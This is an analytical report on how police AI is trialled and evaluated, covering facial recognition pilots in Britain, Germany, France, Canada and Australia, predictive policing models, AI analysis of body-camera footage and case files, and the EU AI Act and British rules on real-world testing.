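South Wales Police ran 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, at events including football matches, concerts, royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Evaluators from Cardiff University recorded no specific objective beyond testing the system's "overall utility". The force said it wanted to know whether the cameras prevented crime, but the evaluators could not measure any effect.

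The force's watchlists contained pictures of varying quality, including some from social media, and poor ones reportedly reduced the system's performance significantly. The evaluators ran a separate, controlled field trial to study image quality, which isolated the problem more clearly than dozens of live operations had. The police adjusted their watchlists as a result.

Both British forces also had large teams of officers ready to respond to alerts. A normal patrol would have far fewer officers, so the system may lead to fewer arrests in everyday policing than it did in the trials.

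Edward Bridges challenged two of the South Wales deployments with the support of Liberty, a human rights organisation. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal the following year, when the judges ruled the trials unlawful. They found that the force's rules left officers too much choice over where to put the cameras and whom to look for. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. The force had also failed to check the software for bias, and its data protection assessment had wrongly concluded that the cameras did not interfere with the right to private life.

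The judgment did not ban live facial recognition. The court accepted that the police's common-law powers to prevent crime could be a sufficient legal basis for it, but did not decide whether it was lawful in general. Bridges was not on a watchlist, so the judges did not consider whether the police could use custody photographs of people who had not been charged. They did not consider the match threshold either. People still disagree about whether the court approved the technology in principle.

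The court applied the ordinary law on privacy, data protection and equality, and calling a deployment a trial did not exempt the force from any of it. But a police force could comply with the judgment by writing tighter rules and a better assessment, and police continued to use live facial recognition.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

The 2026 trials were much larger. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police had scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations by late September, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system. In Western Australia, police cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, and the trial led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. The Croydon pilot is the closest British comparison.

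| Trial | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2016–2019 | about 18,260 | 30 or more | 0.16% or more | 71% to 81% (last six trials) |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Croydon, 2025–2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | at most 0.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.0007% | at most 7% |

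For Croydon and Western Australia, the last column is calculated by counting one correct alert per arrest. Other correct alerts did not lead to an arrest, or may not have, so the true shares are probably lower. The range for London depends on how many of the four people officers lost were on the watchlist.

The station trial had slightly fewer errors per face than Western Australia's, but every one of its alerts was wrong.

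A third ratio, the number of people scanned per arrest, helps in deciding whether the scanning is proportionate. Police scanned about 2,700 people for each arrest in Croydon and about 11,300 in Western Australia. At the London stations, they scanned half a million people without making an arrest.

Even a correct alert may not be useful. In the first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts. The force recorded all of them as correct but took no action after 14. Some of those people may have been complying with court conditions that officers only needed to check. Even so, reporting only the accuracy of the alerts would hide that more than two in five led to no action.

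### A trial with no matches

The station cameras scanned half a million faces without producing a correct alert, which suggests that the crowd contained hardly anyone the police were looking for. If the cameras would recognise 89% of people on the watchlist, as NEC's software did in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the chance of missing two such people in a row would be about 1%, so probably no more than one walked past. If they would recognise only half, as Corsight's software did in Chelmsford, four could plausibly have passed unnoticed.

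That inference fails if the cameras worked so badly that they recognised almost nobody. The walks by police volunteers are meant to test for this, so the rate at which the cameras recognised the volunteers is the most important number for interpreting the trial.

The small number of targets was partly deliberate. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that the force said it had set a high bar for the offenders it sought. The force's policy describes watchlists of several hundred to a few thousand people, compared with about 16,800 on the Metropolitan Police's lists in January 2026. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics expert, says success also depends on the place and the time of day. He said that deterring shoplifters in a supermarket was quite different from catching people on public transport, in comments published by the *Guardian* and relayed by Российская газета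 in *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026).

A narrow watchlist is better for privacy, but it makes a trial look unsuccessful if people judge it by arrests. The easiest way to get more arrests is to look for more people, including those suspected of less serious offences. London's earlier trials produced most of their arrests after the lists grew. A police force could make more arrests this way without improving the software, but it would expose many more people to being stopped.

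The force had not clearly said what would count as failure. British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* says the trial's purpose is to assess operational effectiveness, the effect on public safety and suitability for future use. The policy lists measures including arrests, charges and recorded crime, and its guideline is that no more than 0.1% of faces should trigger false alerts in most situations. The station trial could have produced 500 false alerts and no correct ones and still met that guideline.

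By June, the force had scanned 330,000 faces without a correct alert. In August it extended the pilot to November and added Underground stations, starting with Victoria (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). The extension was arguably reasonable, since moving the cameras could show whether the location was the problem. But if the scans had led to arrests, that would also have been a reason to continue, so without a stopping rule the force could justify more scanning whatever the result. The first 18 deployments had cost £320,786 in equipment hire and policing, or nearly £18,000 each.

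### The critics' case

Big Brother Watch compares the station cameras to a "digital police line-up" and considers it unfair to put innocent people through identity checks on their way to a train. This objection, like the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case for a ban, would hold even if the system never made a false match.

Consent is another problem. Fussey and Murray point out that someone who avoids a research camera is declining to take part, whereas a police officer may see the same behaviour as suspicious. In Romford, a man covered his face as he passed the cameras and was fined for disorderly behaviour. Officers at the Stratford trials were told that turning away was not suspicious in itself, but some still treated avoidance as a reason to intervene. In the first few London trials, passers-by could not avoid the cameras.

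Critics also object that false alerts fall unequally across ethnic groups. BBC News reports that eight of ten false alerts in one Metropolitan Police review involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if the alerts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the black share runs from 44% to 97%, and only about 14% of Londoners are black, so the small sample alone does not adequately explain the imbalance. The force may have put its cameras in places where many more black people live or shop, and the make-up of the watchlist matters too, but these explanations would need to account for a large gap.

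EC1 Echo reports that 72% of Greater London respondents to an Opinium poll wanted the public to have a say in the matter, and two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly. According to SC Media, Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament has legislated.

The Croydon results are the strongest evidence against the claim that live facial recognition is simply ineffective. The Metropolitan Police reports that they include 37 arrests for breaching court-imposed conditions, and one arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. However, the force has not shown how many of those arrests depended on the cameras.

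### Trials without alerts or without identification

A pilot in Edmonton, Canada, avoided one of these harms. In December 2025, about 50 officers wore body cameras with facial recognition software from the American company Axon. The software compared the people they met with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts and staff reviewed possible matches later, so a false match could not lead to a stop.

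This is *shadow running*, in which the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output at the time. It can reveal false matches under realistic conditions. On body cameras it might also reveal some misses, because officers often learn the names of the people they deal with and testers could check those names against the watchlist. But people who met an officer could not easily decline the scan, and the police started before Alberta's privacy commissioner had finished reviewing their privacy assessment. It is also technically easy to turn on live alerts once the software and watchlist are in place.

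A French law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, let the authorities try software that detects eight kinds of event in live video of large gatherings, such as abandoned objects, crowd surges and people entering forbidden areas. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. The official evaluation committee found that the software did fairly well at detecting people in forbidden areas but poorly with abandoned objects.

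Watching for a suitcase is less intrusive than checking every face against a list, but the software still analyses everyone in view, and operators who see its alerts can send someone to intervene. The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Before the committee had published its findings, the government said it wanted to continue the experiment, and Parliament voted to extend it to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had been added to an unrelated bill. The government then tried again through its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

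### Whom the trials exposed

The five questions show how much the choice of targets matters. All of these trials captured people who had not consented. In Berlin, the system compared passengers only with volunteers, so it could not identify a passenger as wanted. The London and South Wales trials were meant to identify wanted people. The people on their watchlists had not consented either, and not all of them were suspects, since some lists included people the police considered vulnerable.

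Identifiable data often outlast the live search. British Transport Police immediately deletes the face data of people who do not trigger an alert and deletes images from alerts within 24 hours, but it keeps the underlying video for 31 days. Its assurance that people not on the watchlist "cannot be identified" therefore applies only to the live system, not to later searches of the video.

The police can use such footage because they hold it. But in Berlin and Nice, a list of volunteers' faces had little value to investigators, although video of passengers could still be of some use. Officers acted on alerts in London, South Wales, Croydon and Western Australia, and were ready to act on them at the stations. Officers in Edmonton did not act on alerts, and the Nice trial only staged the police response.

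### Whether pilots become permanent

What remains after a trial is the hardest of the five questions to answer when the trial begins. The outcomes of six of them differ considerably:

| Trial | People exposed | What was learned | Success defined beforehand | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 312 and 201 volunteers, plus passengers | Recognition rates, disputed between 12% and 80% | No | A decision to add ordinary cameras, with no immediate face recognition |
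| Nice | Eight volunteers, plus visitors at one entrance | Very little about accuracy | No | Plans for longer trials and a request for a law |
| London, 2016–2019 | About 18,260 faces scanned | Most alerts were wrong, and officers acted on many of them | No | Permanent use from January 2020 |
| South Wales | Crowds at 69 deployments | Poor pictures matter; the effect on crime is unknown | No | A judgment against the force, then further police use |
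| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 faces scanned | Almost nobody on the watchlist came past, if the cameras worked | Measures, but no clear pass mark | An extension to more stations |
| France | Crowds at large events and in stations | Results varied by type of event | The law required an evaluation | Repeated attempts to extend the experiment |

London is the clearest case of a pilot becoming permanent. On 6 January 2026, a six-hour deployment in Ilford scanned about 18,285 faces, as many as the ten earlier trials combined. Its watchlist was seven times as long as the longest used in those trials. The Metropolitan Police has also regularly used static cameras in Croydon since the pilot there.

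Berlin is a partial counterexample, because the interior ministry did not leave the test system running. The Federal Police evaluated the trial favourably, but in January 2020 the ministry decided not to install facial recognition at stations immediately and to add more ordinary cameras instead. The trial had run on cameras that were already in the station, so a larger network would make it easier to introduce the software later.

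Neither volunteer trial led directly to permanent facial recognition, while the British trials with real watchlists all led to further use or an extension. One explanation is that a force gets used to making arrests with a system and does not want to give them up, whereas it loses no arrests by ending a volunteer trial. Another is that forces that start with real watchlists have more or less decided to adopt the technology already. Legal differences also matter, since French authorities lacked a clear basis for large live trials. Six cases are too few to tell which of these explanations are right.

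The cases are also a poor sample. Yeung and Li chose the four for the publicity and public engagement they attracted, left out trials with little accessible information, and used only English-language sources. Such a study would probably not include a small pilot that a force quietly abandoned, so the true share of pilots that become permanent could be much lower. It might also leave out pilots that quietly turned into routine use.

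These trials show that poor or incomplete results are not enough to end a pilot, but they do not show that pilots usually become permanent. The clearest checks came from outside the police forces running the cameras: the interior ministry in Germany, the Court of Appeal in Britain and the Constitutional Council in France. Only the German ministry was deciding whether to adopt the technology after the trial. The two courts ruled on whether the authorities had followed the law, which a government can change.

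## Testing police AI that does not recognise faces

If testers know who walked past a camera, they can mark each face match as right or wrong. It is harder to mark the output of software that predicts crimes, describes video or summarises case files. No police force has a complete list of the crimes committed in its area, and experienced officers can disagree about what belongs in a summary.

The police usually already hold the records or recordings needed for these tests, so testers don't need to film a crowd. But a test may still create a privacy problem by joining records that different organisations kept apart, or by making it possible to search footage that nobody had time to watch.

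One of the two ways to measure such software without affecting live cases is *replay*, in which testers run it on past records as if they were new and compare its output with what happened next. Replay needs a trustworthy record of the outcome and an archive with reliable dates, so that testers can hide from the software everything the police learned later.

*Shadow running*, as in Edmonton's body-camera pilot, runs the software on current cases but keeps its output from officers. It requires access to live records, secure storage for the output, and enough time to learn the outcomes. It is slower than replay but more realistic, because an archived file may include corrections that officers added weeks after they would have needed the software's answer.

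### What crime records measure

Police records reflect where the police looked as well as where crime occurred. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that the chance of the police learning of a crime varies with race, sex and age.

Suppose that two districts each have 100 offences a year, but the police patrol the first much more heavily and record 60 offences there and 20 in the second. Software that learns from these records will send officers to the first district. The next year's records, collected under the same patrols, will again show 75% of recorded crime there, so a replay will score the software as 75% accurate, even though half the crime happened in the second district. If the police follow the predictions, a feedback loop can shift the recorded offences to 70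 and 10, which raises the score to about 88% without any change in crime.

Testers can reduce the problem by using outcomes that depend less on patrols. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, combining police, hospital and ambulance data can identify stable hotspots of violence. Using the combined data makes the test fairer, but it also creates a reason to give police access to health records. Hospitals could avoid giving that access by supplying only the number of stab wounds in each area, since a test of predictions about places doesn't need patients' names.

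A replay should also compare the software's predictions with what the police already know. In July 2020, West Midlands Police's data laboratory proposed predicting knife crime over four-week periods in areas of more than a square kilometre. The hotspots were mostly city centres and had been for about 20 years, according to ethics committee minutes published by the elected commissioner who oversees the force (West Midlands PCC, 2020). A model could score well by predicting the city centres every time, but the laboratory's analyst said the real value would be in finding unusual locations, so the test should score those separately.

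At the same meeting, the laboratory reported that it had dropped another idea, predicting violence from reports of community tension. It had looked for a link in existing records, found none strong enough to be useful, and never built the model. This test required no new data and probably took less effort than any other test of police AI in either country discussed here.

### The West Midlands violence model

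West Midlands Police led the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project that tried to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within 24 months. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes a model built from crime, custody, intelligence and organised crime records from the West Midlands, West Yorkshire, Warwickshire and West Mercia forces.

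The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias. But the inputs included how often intelligence reports mentioned a person, which measures police attention as well as the person's behaviour. The outcome was a criminal charge, which also depends on what the police find out.

The team tested the model by replay, training it on records from before 2014 and checking its predictions against 2015 and 2016. They reported its *precision*, the share of people it flagged who went on to offend, as 54% in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire. Even at the reported rate, 46 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands would have been false alarms. In November 2019, the team described the model as nearly ready for use.

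Four months later, the team reported in the National Data Analytics Solution's *Proposed Approach to develop an Ethical Framework* (2020) that a coding error in the definition of the training data had made the model "unviable". The team could not use the available data to identify people before their first such offence "with any degree of precision".

The replay had missed the error, which surfaced while the team was reworking the model's inputs for live use. The replay may have missed it because the same faulty definition also shaped the test data, in which case using later years would not have helped. Replay checks whether predictions match the outcomes in a dataset, so someone also has to check by hand that those outcomes mean what the testers think they mean.

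Precision can mislead even without a coding error. Like the share of face alerts that are correct, it falls when there are few people to find. Comments from an internal reviewer suggest that about one in ten people in the training data were future offenders, a far higher share than among everyone known to the police. Take an invented model that flags half of future offenders and 5% of everyone else:

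| People in the test | Future offenders flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of whom 100 will offend | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 100,000, of whom 100 will offend | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |

If the West Midlands test data had the same mix as the training data, the reported precision would have fallen sharply in real use. A replay therefore has to include everyone the police would score.

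The ethics committee called the error a "stark reminder" of the risks, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020). It also asked whether police data contain enough relevant information to predict violence at all. The team returned in July with a redesigned model that listed the 100 people at highest risk. The committee unanimously advised rejecting it because the team had not shown how the model improved on existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how the police would avoid treating young people unjustly.

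Testing thus stopped the original model before officers used it, but the data system built for the model remained. The team considered its new ability to take in data from different forces "well worthwhile" despite the model's failure. Partner forces had sent their records to a shared cloud system, with weekly updates planned. Minutes from West Midlands PCC (2022) show that by November 2021 the project was receiving data from West Yorkshire Police every seven days for a dashboard. In 2019, the project had argued that the violence model had minimal impact on privacy because the police already held the data. But the risk scores were new, and pooling the records of several forces made them easier to analyse together.

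A more accurate model would not have satisfied everyone either. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to rate uses of police AI in groups. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how well it worked.

### Predictions for Plainfield

Journalists tested another prediction tool years after the police had bought it. Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold software that predicted where particular types of crime would occur. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), Sankin and Mattu examined 23,631 predictions generated for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or below 0.43%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

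The journalists counted only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled. Geolitica maintained that patrols deter crime, so if an officer visited a place and nothing happened, the prediction might have been wrong or the visit might have prevented a crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that only Plainfield supplied records of officers' visits for a long enough period. Another jurisdiction provided two days of records, and the rest said they had no such data or that the data were not public.

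The result is strong evidence that few of these predictions would have led an officer to a crime. It is weaker evidence about whether the software predicted crime better than chance, because crime in any one place on any one day is rare. If 0.1% of ordinary places had a matching crime over the same period, the software would be about four times as good as chance, though still of little use to a patrol; if 0.4% did, it would be no better than chance. Excluding patrolled places could also make the software look worse if officers tended to visit the places where crime was most likely. The analysis also counts a correct prediction as a failure if nobody reported the crime.

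In a shadow run, no officer would have seen the predictions, so there would have been no need to exclude places where officers had followed them. Ordinary patrols would still have affected the results, but the police could have measured the success rate before relying on the software.

This test intruded little on privacy. It needed the place, time and type of each crime but no names, and the most sensitive records showed where police officers had been. The Markup published its data and code, so others can repeat the analysis.

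### Video and sound

Police body cameras produce far more footage than anyone can watch. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours. Software that describes video could help, but tools already in use have had little testing. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports that two American police departments routinely used a tool that analysed body-camera audio, though no one had assessed its accuracy.

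Their November 2026 study tested four tasks: identifying knives from photographs, finding events in body-camera video, describing events without inventing any, and transcribing speech and attributing it to the right speaker. British police forces use the knife tool, KnifeHunter. The body-camera system is experimental, and no police force has tried it.

KnifeHunter compares a photograph of a seized knife with 25,250 pictures of 543 types of knife. Most of the types came from a police evidence store, and the rest came from a retailer and Border Force seizures. The researchers added about 125,000 other images to make the search harder. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is 100% if every search ranks all the pictures of the right knife above everything else. KnifeHunter scored 85.7% on 443 moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on 150 hard ones, many of them from investigations.

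The score on the harder test is probably the better guide to police use, but nobody has measured accuracy in the field. The study did not test knives missing from the catalogue, for which any match is wrong. A wrong match can matter because the tool also reports whether the knife could be an offensive weapon under British law. Still, the test needed no data about people, and an officer can check the match against the knife.

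For the body-camera test, the researchers used 27 recordings that were already public, lasting 118 minutes in total. News outlets had published 24 of them and police forces three. The researchers cut out studio shots and anything with a broadcaster's logo, then compared four systems:

| System | Where the main model runs | Event score (F1) | Reported events the footage does not support | Speech with the wrong speaker or missed |
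|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | Local computer | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's servers | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Alibaba's servers | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Local computer | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events that the system finds. A reported event counts as correct only if its type is right and its timing roughly matches. Every system sent its text output to OpenAI's GPT-5 for labelling, so none ran entirely on local computers.

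The best system got only 5.7% of words wrong but missed more than a quarter of the speech or attributed it to the wrong speaker. A transcript can therefore get almost every word right and still attribute a suspect's threat to a witness. On the three recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise, which may matter most when people dispute what the police did, the best system's event score fell to 49.7.

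These figures are a rough guide. Two other AI models drafted the list of events and human annotators corrected it, so the annotators may have missed events that the models overlooked. Another model judged whether the footage supported each reported event, though it agreed with people on 96 of 100 examples. The researchers built the winning system themselves and used the recordings when designing their prompts. They did not measure how often human reviewers make the same mistakes. Newer models may well do better.

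Using footage published by news outlets protected police files but made the test less realistic. News outlets publish dramatic incidents, and someone later challenged the police's use of force in six of the 27 recordings. The median recording lasted under two and a half minutes, whereas much police footage is long and uneventful. The models' training data may also have included the videos or news reports about them.

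Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that making footage public does not mean the people in it consented, especially those filmed at traumatic moments. They release links and annotations but no video, and people in the footage can ask them to remove annotations. They also do not label anyone's ethnicity, which protects privacy but makes it impossible to tell whether the systems work equally well for different ethnic groups.

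A replay on footage the police already hold would be more realistic, but the force would have to keep the footage on its own computers or agree strict terms with a provider. Footage that nobody has watched is hard to use against the people in it, but a test that transcribes the whole archive and lists every event would make it searchable. The force would therefore also have to delete the output.

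### Case files and language models

Language models can transcribe interviews, translate messages from a suspect's phone or summarise a file for an officer taking over a case. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a workshop that their research project, PROBabLE Futures, held with the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council in November 2025. Participants tried four systems and discussed how to test them.

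Their policy brief, published in May 2026, warns that synthetic or overly clean data may lack the variety of real police work and so hide errors. One participant gave the examples of regional accents, shouting, whispering, background noise and several people talking at once. The brief recommends testing on real police data wherever possible, and British guidance likewise tells forces to test on their own data.

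This finding comes from people's judgement. The brief does not compare the same system's error rates on real and invented files, and it recommends that evaluators investigate the difference. The concern is still plausible, and the fall in scores on noisy body-camera footage supports it.

Scoring text is also harder than scoring a match. Participants thought human experts should set the standard, but recognised that officers would disagree about the ideal summary. One pointed out that the wrong 5% of a transcript could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". The brief therefore asks evaluators to weight errors by the harm they could do, so that a missing "not" counts for more than a missing "um".

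Unclear figures can confuse even the people running a test. West Midlands Police told its ethics committee that a tool for finding modern slavery in police records had a *recall* of 60.6%, meaning it found 60.6% of the real cases and missed 39.4%. The force also said that 17.02% of cases were not identified. Both figures can be right only if the second is a share of all the records tested, including those with no slavery. The committee sensibly asked instead how many people the tool would identify, how many of those would be wrong, and how many victims it would miss.

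The brief recommends starting live tests with less sensitive crimes such as shoplifting. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but good results there are weak evidence of how the AI will perform in an interview with a distressed victim. Consent is also hardest to obtain from such victims, who may not understand the request or feel free to refuse. The brief suggests that police may need another legal basis, such as necessity, and should still tell people what they are doing.

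### Redacted, rewritten and invented files

Testers can replace real case files in several ways, and each loses something different.

*Redaction* removes names, addresses and other identifying details from a real file but keeps the spelling mistakes, contradictions and police jargon that make real files difficult. But if black bars replace every name, the test can't show whether the software confuses two people. It is better to give each person one false name throughout, as long as people who shared a surname, such as two brothers, still do.

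Redaction often fails to hide who is in the file. A town of 100,000 people and 1,000 streets would have perhaps 625 women aged 34. That is fewer than one per street on average, so age, sex and street are often enough to identify someone. An unusual crime can identify its victim without any of these details, because a neighbour, or anyone with a search engine, can match it to a news report. Recordings are harder to anonymise, since a voice can identify the speaker and disguising it would change what a transcription test measures.

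*Rewriting* also changes the facts, for example by moving a burglary to another town and altering the ages and dates. This makes re-identification harder, although someone still has to read the original. But whoever rewrites the file may also tidy it. A language model, for instance, may turn a rambling statement into clear prose, which would make the test too easy. An actor could perform a rewritten interview, keeping the interruptions and hesitations but not the victim's voice.

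*Invented files* expose nobody if their writers don't copy a real case. The writers also know the right answer, so they can plant traps, such as a confession that the suspect retracts 40 pages later. They can make as many versions as they need to measure rare errors. If the AI reversed no confessions in 300 independent files, the Rule of 3 would show with 95% confidence that this error affects at most 1% of similar files. However, the files contain only the difficulties their writers think of.

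The best approach is probably to use invented files for most testing and check them against a small sample of real ones inside the force. If the software makes the same kinds of errors at similar rates on both, later tests can rely on the invented set. If it does worse on the real files, the testers can write new invented files that reproduce the problem. Only the error counts and a description of the problem need to leave the force. This fits with Ogbonna and colleagues' suggestion that outsiders design the test and the police supply the sensitive data. They also propose a shared national store of anonymised or invented files. Invented files would be much safer to share, because anonymised files from many forces would give more information to anyone trying to identify people.

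### Where shadow running is harmless

The privacy risk depends on what the software reads and what it leaves behind:

| | Crime prediction | Body-camera footage | Real case files | Invented case files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured without consent | People in police records | Everyone the cameras filmed | Suspects, victims and witnesses | Nobody |
| Identifiable data | Little for places; pooled records and scores for people | Faces, voices and new transcripts | Personal details, often even after redaction | None, if the authors copied no real case |
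| Usable for policing | Yes, if the police can see the scores | Yes, if the police keep the transcripts | The originals already were | No |
| Officers act on the output | No, in a replay or sealed shadow run | No, in a replay or sealed shadow run | No, in a replay or sealed shadow run | No |
| What remains | Possibly a shared database | Possibly a searchable archive | Any copies and summaries | A reusable test set |

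Shadow running adds almost no surveillance if the police already collect the material and learn nothing new about anyone from the software. A force could use the software to transcribe interviews it already records, compare the results with the official transcripts, and then delete the software's versions. It should run the software on its own computers, since the people interviewed have not agreed to have their words sent to a company.

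Testing risk scores for people can create a new surveillance tool even when the software uses only existing records. The test produces a ranked list of everyone known to the police, and a commander investigating a stabbing would have a strong reason to open it. Scores for places are less dangerous, and testers can lock them away until the prediction period ends.

Keeping the output secret can also do harm. In the November 2021 minutes, a member of the West Midlands committee worried that failing to act on signs that someone was vulnerable could be a major missed opportunity. Testers of a tool that looks for victims therefore need to decide in advance when they would disclose its output. Running the tool on old, closed cases largely avoids this dilemma.

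A test that hides the software's output from officers can still do harm if the software needs new sensors. A gunshot detector, for example, needs microphones in the street, which pick up sound whether or not officers receive alerts. Testers could first play it recorded gunshots at a firing range, then install microphones in public only if it passed.

New access to records can be just as intrusive. In 2016, Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that it has included police intelligence, mental health records and teenage pregnancies, and that few residents knew about it for many years. Developers could run a prediction tool on such a database for a year without showing any officer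 a score, but they would first have to combine those records.

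## Rules for authorising tests and deleting their data

Whether a police force must restrict access to a test's output or delete it depends on the country. The European Union has rules written for AI tests, Britain relies mainly on professional guidance and general law, and the American federal rule binds only federal agencies.

### Real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

Article 60 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers tests of high-risk AI outside the laboratory, before a developer sells the system or anyone puts it into service. High-risk systems include facial recognition in public places and many other police tools. The conditions, which RGPD's *Article 60* reproduces, include these:

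- The developer submits a testing plan to the national authority that checks products against EU law. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test lasts at most six months. The developer can add another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.
- The developer registers the test, but a police test goes into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.
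- It must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system recommends.
- The people tested give informed consent, unless the police exception applies.

The exception covers law enforcement tests where asking for consent "would prevent the AI system from being tested". The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the people tested, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

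A strict reading of this exception allows very little. Police can test a camera's accuracy on volunteers, so asking for consent doesn't prevent that kind of test. A trial like Croydon's would not qualify because an arrest is plainly a negative effect. Shadow running, as in Edmonton, is the remaining option, but it might not qualify either if being scanned is itself a negative effect. The courts in *Bridges* treated scanning as an interference with private life, and if regulators took the same view, the police could not test live facial recognition on a crowd without consent. Regulators will probably be more lenient, since the exception would otherwise have little use for live facial recognition.

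It is also unclear whom the conditions protect, though the better reading is that they cover passers-by caught on camera as well as volunteers. The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* describe a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which a passer-by arguably doesn't. If passers-by are not subjects, the duties on consent, negative effects and deletion would not cover them. But an exception for people whom testers cannot ask for consent would make little sense if it applied only to people who had signed up, and critics of the Berlin trial argued that its passengers were subjects. Even as subjects, passers-by would lack a real right to withdraw, because a subject withdraws by revoking consent and they never gave any.

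The testing plan has to describe the test's objectives, methods, place, population and duration. The definition does not mention a pass mark, and the Act leaves the plan's details to the European Commission. Yeung and Li want the Commission to use that power to require responsible testing, which they say includes stating the purpose and the criteria for success beforehand. They add that ethics committees review university research on people, while most technology tests elsewhere have not had such review. Article 60 preserves any ethical review that other laws require but does not add one.

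Article 60 leaves a larger gap for finished products, because it applies only before a system reaches the market or enters service. If a force pilots software that the company already sells in the EU, the pilot probably counts as ordinary use, even if the force considers it experimental.

### Reusing police records in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI for a limited time. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 59* lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They may do so only if they need the data to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI and anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. They must keep the data in an isolated environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. They must delete the data when they leave the sandbox, or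 earlier if the retention period ends.

Under these conditions, the BKA would have had to explain why its 2019 test needed photographs of three million people. But Article 59 does not by itself authorise the police to reuse their records. They need a specific EU or national law to do that, and the same conditions then apply inside the sandbox. Outside the sandbox, Article 59 leaves other legal bases for testing intact, so a country can pass a looser law. Germany's bill on police data, for example, would not strictly require that anonymous data be inadequate before police could test with personal data.

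Checking compliance may also be difficult. The developer controls the isolated environment and, unless another law requires longer, only has to keep the processing logs while it is in the sandbox. An inspector who arrives a year after it leaves may therefore find neither the data nor a record of who used them. The authority must publish a summary of each project, but the summary need not include sensitive operational police data.

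A new Article 4a covers sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that testers need to check for bias. Developers and users of AI may process such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. No other party may have access. This prevents leaks but could also exclude an independent laboratory, unless the laboratory counts as working on the police force's behalf.

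### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but not the articles on testing. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 has applied since August.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data for bias checks (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
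| Real-world tests (Article 60) and reuse of data in sandboxes (Article 59) | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox in operation | by 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk police AI | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use | by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

Article 59 may be of little use for now. Governments have until August 2027 to open a sandbox, and the requirements that would justify reusing the data don't apply to police AI until December 2027.

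The delay also weakens Article 60. A test does not count as putting the system into service if it meets all the article's conditions. It may lose that protection if it breaks them, but the main duties for a system in service do not apply until December 2027. For the next year, a force could therefore find it easier under the AI Act to start using a system than to test it properly. Data protection law and the Act's bans still apply, including its restrictions on live facial recognition by the police.

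### Britain: test on your own data

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, tells forces in *Validation and verification* to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, "regardless of how much testing it has undergone before". Forces should also run a bias audit by dividing the data into groups at risk and comparing the results. The guidance gives the example of software trained on domestic abuse records, which might work badly for male victims.

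This is reasonable because Essex Police's cameras did much worse than expected from the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software, and because forces differ in the people they deal with and the quality of their records.

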